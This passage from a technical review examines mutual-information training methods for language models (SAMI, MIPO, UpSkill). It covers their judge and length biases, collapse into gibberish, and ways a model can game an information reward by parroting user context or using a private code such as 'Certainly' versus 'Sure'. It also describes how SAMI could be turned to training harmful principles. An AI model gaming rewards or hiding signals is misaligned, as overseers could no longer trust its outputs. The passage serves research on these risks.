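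The judges are a bigger concern. Nam and colleagues validated them against real people's choices and report about 92% to 94% agreement, but they count ties as correct, so a judge that gave every response the same score would reach 100%. On Community Alignment, Qwen2.5 3B, which they didn't use as the final judge, reached 100% agreement by this measure even though it scored the preferred response higher only 6% of the time and tied on the rest.

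For the two judges that produced the main results, strict agreement was between 63% and 78%. When these judges gave the two responses different scores, they scored the user's choice higher about 90% of the time. But some of this agreement comes from the judge's prompt, which includes a description of the user's preferences that GPT-4o wrote after seeing which response the user had picked.

The scoring instructions also closely match the training objective. The judge gives a 1 if a response is general and a 5 if it sufficiently addresses the user's preference, so a high score shows that a response looks personalised, not that it is accurate or useful. Length may also matter. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to favour long answers, and the trained model's answer is longer than the untrained model's in all four of their published comparisons. They don't report win rates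 corrected for length.

### What "no human supervision" leaves out

On PRISM and Community Alignment, MIPO relies on preference descriptions that GPT-4o inferred from people's own choices. The claim that it needs no human supervision therefore holds for the pairing step and the mathematics experiments, but not for this whole personalisation pipeline.

Nam and colleagues reply that every baseline received the same descriptions and that they were testing only how well a model adapts to them. This is a good answer to the worry that the comparison was unfair, because personalised prompting had the same information and still did worse. They add that most real datasets don't include people's own statements of what they want, and that even reward models given such statements or past conversations predict preferences with only 60–62% accuracy. A deployed system would still need a source of descriptions,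 and these results don't show how MIPO performs when the descriptions are wrong.

### Why larger models gain less

Nam and colleagues suggest that larger models had already been trained heavily on benchmarks such as GSM8K. This is plausible for mathematics, where Qwen2.5 7B started at 91.7%. It doesn't explain the personalisation results, where combining AI feedback with a mutual information reward raised the same model's score from 69.0% to 76.3%.

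The final scores suggest another reason. After MIPO, the three Qwen models averaged 71.2%, 71.7% and 71.4%, from smallest to largest, and the two Llama models averaged 89.3% and 89.5%. Within each family, MIPO brought every model to about the same level, and the larger ones started closer to it. MIPO may teach small models to make visible use of what they know about the user, as larger models already tend to do. Getting past that level seems to require judging which personalised answer is better, and a 7B model can do that more reliably than a 1.5B one.

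The 70B experiment is Nam and colleagues' main response to doubts about scale and judges. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on Multifaceted Bench, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave it win rates of 54% to 62%. These judges are stronger, come from outside the Llama family and couldn't declare a tie, which removes several of the problems above.

If the test used the same 84 items, however, the standard error is more than 5 points, and the four judges' scores aren't independent because they read the same answers. The result makes a small benefit at 70B likely. It can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models get larger, because win rates from forced choices aren't comparable with win rates that count ties as wins. The stronger judges also didn't score the small models, for which the largest gains are claimed.

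None of these experiments had people rate MIPO's answers. This matters especially for personalisation because simulated users in the PRISM follow-up matched individual people's judgements poorly. The largest model tested is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may already adapt to users about as well as this training could teach them to.

Nam and colleagues also report no tests of honesty or harmful behaviour. Geng and colleagues ran six safety evaluations on their models, so such tests are practical at this scale. The most useful one for MIPO might be to check whether training makes the model more likely to agree with a false belief in the user context.

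## What goes wrong when mutual information is optimised hard?

SAMI's published models were trained for at most 12 gradient steps, and MIPO makes one to three passes through its data at a low learning rate. Training is limited partly because, when researchers trained for longer or used higher learning rates, some models stopped producing sensible text, in a few cases even though their information reward was still high.

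### Gibberish and forgetting

Fränken and colleagues warn that without regularisation, a model trained with SAMI can forget what it had learned and output gibberish. This can happen because the loss depends only on how the log probabilities of a few responses compare with one another. Suppose two responses start with log probabilities of about −20 under their own constitutions and −21 or −22 under each other's. If training lowers these to −60 and −70 respectively, each response matches its constitution with a probability above 0.9999, and the bound reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats. But both responses are now 40 nats less likely than before, even under their own constitutions. The lost probability has gone to other text, which the loss doesn't require to be fluent.

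The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Fränken and colleagues report that it didn't help in early tests, but they give no figures. It would probably have little effect in their setup, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero when the trained model equals the reference model, and SAMI never moves more than a few steps from the pretrained model. The penalty could still help in a longer run.

More varied principles may also allow longer training. Fränken and colleagues expected the variety to prevent overfitting, so they doubled the number of steps for Llama 3 70B. Nam and colleagues trained for much longer when they used SAMI as a baseline for personalisation, making a full pass over thousands of prompts. SAMI still came close to MIPO on four of the five models, so longer training doesn't always ruin a model. These models were already instruction-tuned, which may have made them more stable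 than the pretrained models SAMI was designed for.

Forgetting is harder to spot than gibberish. Fränken and colleagues tested only dialogue and summarisation, so their results wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at arithmetic or translation.

### Longer answers

SAMI's comparison between responses favours longer text, as did the judge in the dialogue experiment. Without the length correction, win rates against the pretrained model were higher in later iterations.

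Longer responses also give more evidence of their context. Suppose each sentence is 0.5 nats more likely under its own constitution than under the other one. A reader would assign the right constitution a probability of 0.73 after two sentences and 0.95 after six, although the sentences are no better. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where training makes the highest-scoring responses more common.

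Including a request for brevity in the principles worked in the summarisation experiment. Fränken and colleagues also suggest length penalties. Averaging the information over tokens would remove the reward for length, but it would favour short phrases that reveal the principles. A five-token phrase carrying 6 nats would score 1.2 nats per token, while a full answer of 60 tokens carrying 12 nats would score 0.2.

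### Collapse under the information reward alone

UpSkill normally combines its reward for revealing the skill number with a reward for correct answers. To isolate the information reward, Shah and colleagues trained three models on it alone, without a KL penalty. Training often collapsed within the planned 2,000 steps. For Llama and Qwen 7B, they therefore tested the last checkpoint before the collapse, from step 200 for Llama and step 800 for Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with a KL penalty. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved with one attempt and with five:

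| Model | Before training | Information only | Information and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 61.6 / 91.2 | 55.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 75.2 / 91.2 | 77.6 / 92.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 21.8 / 62.0 | 30.2 / 71.2 |

With the information reward alone, Qwen 7B solved 26 more of the 500 test problems in five attempts. Llama solved only four more, which could be chance. Some of Qwen's gain may come from the prompt, because only the trained models saw a strategy number before each question.

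The smallest model lost 8.4 points without the KL penalty and gained 0.8 with it. Either the penalty or a lower learning rate could explain the improvement, because the runs with the penalty also used learning rates 20 to 33 times lower, and Shah and colleagues suspect that the high learning rate contributed to the collapses. The penalty also had a drawback for Qwen 7B, which got most of its five attempts right on 55.0% of problems before training but only 45.6% after training with the penalty.

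Stopping before the collapse is a reasonable remedy, but a developer without correct answers to check against needs another way to tell when it is approaching. One option is to track how likely the responses are under the original model, since gibberish would have a very low probability.

Adding the correctness reward didn't reliably prevent collapse. Shah and colleagues tried four settings on each of the three models, and in four of the 12 runs the accuracy over the last 100 training steps was below 20%. One Llama run ended with an accuracy of 1.0% and an information reward of 6.35, close to the highest in any run. Models often collapsed by learning a separate kind of gibberish for each skill, which reveals the skill number perfectly. Recovering from this is hard because the correctness reward gives GRPO no signal when every attempt is wrong.

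General instability explains two of the four failed runs better than successful gaming does, because they ended with a negative information reward as well as doing badly on correctness. Instability also affected some runs that had only the correctness reward. In contrast, two Qwen runs had the highest information reward of all, 8.05, together with 95.4% accuracy, so a model can reveal its skill number very clearly and still solve the problems.

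UpSkill's main results leave out these failures because Shah and colleagues tested only runs in which the rewards had risen during training. Five of the 12 runs with the information reward and five of the nine without it met that condition. The published gains show what a successful run can achieve, but a developer should expect to discard several runs.

Capping the reward may also help. In the small arithmetic puzzle, a cap of 1.0 gave a five-attempt accuracy of 89.7%, while a looser cap of 1.5 gave 83.0%. Shah and colleagues report that higher caps also made results vary more between runs.

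### Gaming information measured under the model itself

Nam and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning with an information reward for personalisation, calculated from the model being trained:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $c$ is the user's context. The second term is the log probability of the same answer without that context.

A model can raise this reward without changing what it writes when it has a context. Suppose an answer has a log probability of −40 with the context and −45 without it. The reward is the difference, 5. If the log probability without the context falls to −200 and the other stays at −40, the reward rises to 160.

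This works because the objective uses the answer's probability without a context in place of its average probability over all users. The true average can't fall like this, because it includes the user who receives the answer. With two equally common users, no answer can have more than $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of true pointwise mutual information. UpSkill avoids the problem by averaging over all its skills.

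Nam and colleagues used the standard form of reinforcement learning, which makes the trick harder to learn than it appears from the formula. This method treats the reward as a fixed number and makes high-scoring answers more likely in the situation where the model gave them. It doesn't directly train the model to lower the second term, although that term can shift as a side effect. SAMI directly lowers the probability of a response under the wrong constitution, but it averages over the constitutions being compared, which caps the gain from doing this.

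Repeating the context is a simpler way to score well. Suppose a model opens its answer by mentioning the user's mathematics PhD one time in 10 when it knows about the PhD and one time in 100,000 when it doesn't. That opening adds $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats to the score, even if the explanation that follows suits a beginner. SAMI's trained model did something similar when it cited its constitution in its answers.

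A model could also develop a private code. If it began every answer to mathematicians with "Certainly" and every answer to schoolchildren with "Sure", anyone who knew the code could identify the audience from the first word, even if the rest of the answer were the same for both.

### Is a frozen reference model safer?

MIPO measures information under the frozen reference model, and Nam and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to game. In principle, they are right about two of the three tricks. Training can't change the frozen model's probabilities, so it can't lower the second term or give new meanings to "Certainly" and "Sure". But repeating the context does make an answer more informative about the user, so it would raise the score under the frozen model too.

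Their experiments compare reinforcement learning on the information reward, on an AI judge's scores, and on both together. The judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained. The win rates, in percent, are for Community Alignment, PRISM and Multifaceted Bench:

| Model | Prompting | Information only | AI judge only | AI judge and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.0 / 72.2 / 79.8 | 80.2 / 73.4 / 82.2 | 79.8 / 56.9 / 84.1 | 81.0 / 69.1 / 82.9 |
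| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.0 / 76.8 / 83.3 | 72.7 / 73.0 / 90.1 | 90.2 / 80.1 / 90.5 | 74.5 / 80.6 / 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.5 / 39.2 / 39.3 | 39.7 / 32.5 / 36.9 | 50.3 / 13.9 / 39.3 | 59.8 / 16.8 / 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.0 / 49.5 / 63.1 | 72.7 / 50.5 / 66.7 | 77.3 / 48.6 / 70.6 | 74.5 / 51.7 / 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.5 / 58.3 / 70.2 | 79.0 / 54.1 / 72.6 | 80.5 / 63.4 / 76.2 | 86.0 / 64.4 / 78.6 |

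The information reward alone did worse than MIPO in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with prompting, it raised the score in eight and lowered it in seven. Most of the decline was in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which fell from 63.5% to 39.7% on Community Alignment. The other four models barely changed on average. The largest gain was Llama 3B's rise from 83.3% to 90.1% on Multifaceted Bench, but supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers reached 90.5%, so the information reward may not have caused the gain.

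These results don't isolate the effect of freezing the reference model, because MIPO also differs in its training algorithm. The reinforcement learning runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of MIPO's $\beta$, which left the models freer to drift. The same algorithm also lowered Qwen2.5 3B's GSM8K score from 84.5% to 69.8% when the reward was an exact check of the final answer, so the training setup itself may have been unstable. SAMI came close to MIPO even though, like the reinforcement learning runs, it measures information under the model being trained.

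At 7 billion parameters, combining the information reward with the AI judge beat MIPO by 4.5 to 5.7 points on the three datasets and beat the judge alone on all three. These are single runs, and the combined method had an advantage over MIPO because its training judge had almost the same instructions as the final judge. Even so, the results suggest that information measured under the trained model can be useful when another reward discourages empty or irrelevant answers.

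MIPO may be stable partly because its data is fixed. It trains only on answers the reference model has already written, most of which are fluent. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers and rewarding those that score highest, so it is more likely to find strange text with a high reward. Scoring answers with a frozen reference model wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since its probabilities for strange text can be misleading too. Using the frozen model's probabilities as the reward in the same reinforcement learning setup would show how much freezing helps.

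### Which limits on estimation matter in training

Several formal results show that mutual information is hard to measure. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit of $2\ln N + 5$ nats, which arises because a sample can miss rare events. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples, but an average of exponentials can depend almost entirely on it.

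Their argument for KL divergence shows how this leads to a limit. Take two distributions $p$ and $q$ that are very far apart, and mix a small share of $p$ into $q$:

$$\tilde q = \left(1-\tfrac1N\right)q + \tfrac1N\,p$$

The divergence from $p$ to this mixture is at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from the mixture include nothing from the added share, so they look exactly like samples from $q$. A method guaranteed never to overstate the divergence can therefore almost never report more than $\ln N$, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples, even if $p$ is known exactly.

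*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of estimators based on such averages can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. The lowest average mutual information that Oyama and colleagues found between a prompt and a response was 38 nats, and at that level a reliable estimate could need more than $10^{16}$ samples.

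A more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better model either. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) trained invertible networks, which can't lose any information about an image, and found that the image features still became more useful for classification. They also found that looser bounds with simpler critics sometimes produced better features than tighter ones. The same may hold for language models, since ENIGMA's two runs had similar information scores but very different TruthfulQA scores.

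Most of these limits matter less when a developer only needs to know which way to change the model. An estimate that is 50 nats too low for both responses in a pair doesn't affect the comparison between them, but an estimate that is 10 nats too low for only one of them biases training towards the other. SAMI's tendency towards longer answers is an error of this second kind, because SAMI assumes that all responses have the same average probability.

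Variance still matters because it makes the gradient noisy, as Lv and colleagues point out when they argue for stable gradients over accurate estimates. They also describe the Donsker–Varadhan estimator as limited to $\log K$ with $K$ negative samples, but that limit applies to InfoNCE. Their claim also conflicts with their own experiment, where the estimates followed the true value with a single negative sample, although the limit would have been $\log 1 = 0$.

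Noise in a mutual information estimate is most harmful when the estimate is the reward. Shah and colleagues ran into this when they tried to reward differences in meaning between UpSkill's strategies. They had only 30 responses per problem to estimate mutual information from, and some of Qwen's strategies became incoherent or repetitive. Their usual reward doesn't have this problem because a language model can calculate token probabilities exactly under each of the five strategies.

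A ceiling matters if it removes the training signal. In InfoNCE, the weight on a true pairing is one minus its matching probability. Once the gap between the right and wrong context reaches 10 nats, that weight is 0.00005, so the pair contributes almost nothing to further training. MIPO avoids this at the start of training, when its DPO loss gives every pair equal weight.

### Comparison with learned reward models

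A language model begins to over-optimise a learned reward model when it moves towards text that the reward model scores too highly, and new labels on that text can correct the error. A mutual information reward can give its highest scores to useless text, such as a different kind of gibberish for each skill, even when it measures mutual information perfectly. More samples would only make the estimate more precise, so fixing the problem requires something else, such as a check for correct answers, a judge or a KL penalty.

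The recent evidence doesn't show that either kind of reward is safer overall. Nam and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison, although they used an AI judge instead of a reward model fitted to preference labels. Compared with prompting, the average win rate across the five models fell by 0.3 points with the judge's reward and by 2.0 points with the information reward. Both rewards had their worst result with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost 25 points on PRISM with the judge's reward and 24 points on Community Alignment with the information reward.

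The judge improved much more with model size than the information reward did. On the 7B model, the judge gained 4.4 points on average, while the information reward lost 0.4. Small judges often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Llama 1B, for example, gave most answers on Community Alignment the lowest score. A larger model can judge better, but its size doesn't change what the information reward measures.

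Developers can use some of the same safeguards for both mutual information objectives and preference learning. A distance check like the one that Miao, Ding and colleagues developed in 2025 to detect reward hacking should also catch gibberish. It would probably miss answers that repeat the user's context, because these look like ordinary text.

### Teaching harmful principles

Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that SAMI could help train models to follow harmful principles. This risk was already present in their dialogue experiment, where two of the four constitutions told the model to disregard ethics and the law, and the loss rewarded the model for following them too. They measured win rates only under the helpful and harmless constitution, so it isn't known how much better the model became at following the harmful ones.

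The added risk is small for a raw pretrained model, since Mistral 7B already explained how to pick a lock under the harmless constitution. The risk is greater for a model trained to refuse. SAMI needs only a few sentences of principles and some queries, so an attacker wouldn't have to write harmful example answers. Training is also short, and the dialogue experiment needed only eight GPUs.

However, anyone who can train a model's weights could also fine-tune it on harmful examples, so SAMI mainly makes an existing attack easier. The attack also works only if the model sometimes complies. If the model refuses under both the harmless and the harmful constitution, its responses differ too little for training to amplify the difference. An attacker could get around this by keeping only the rare answers that comply. Fränken and colleagues used a similar filter to keep their model from becoming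 evasive.

Developers could reduce the risk by using the harmful constitution only to produce rejected responses. They would keep the comparison that favours the harmless response under the harmless constitution and drop every part of the loss that trains behaviour under the harmful one. This would be similar to combining RLCD's contrasting prompts with a DPO loss. But the model would no longer learn to follow whichever constitution it receives, and that ability is much of SAMI's appeal.

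Another option is to train only on contrasts where both sides are safe, such as formal and casual writing, and rely on the model to apply the same skill to other principles. Llama 3 70B did apply what it had learned to new summary styles, but Fränken and colleagues didn't test whether training on style also makes a model follow safety principles more closely.
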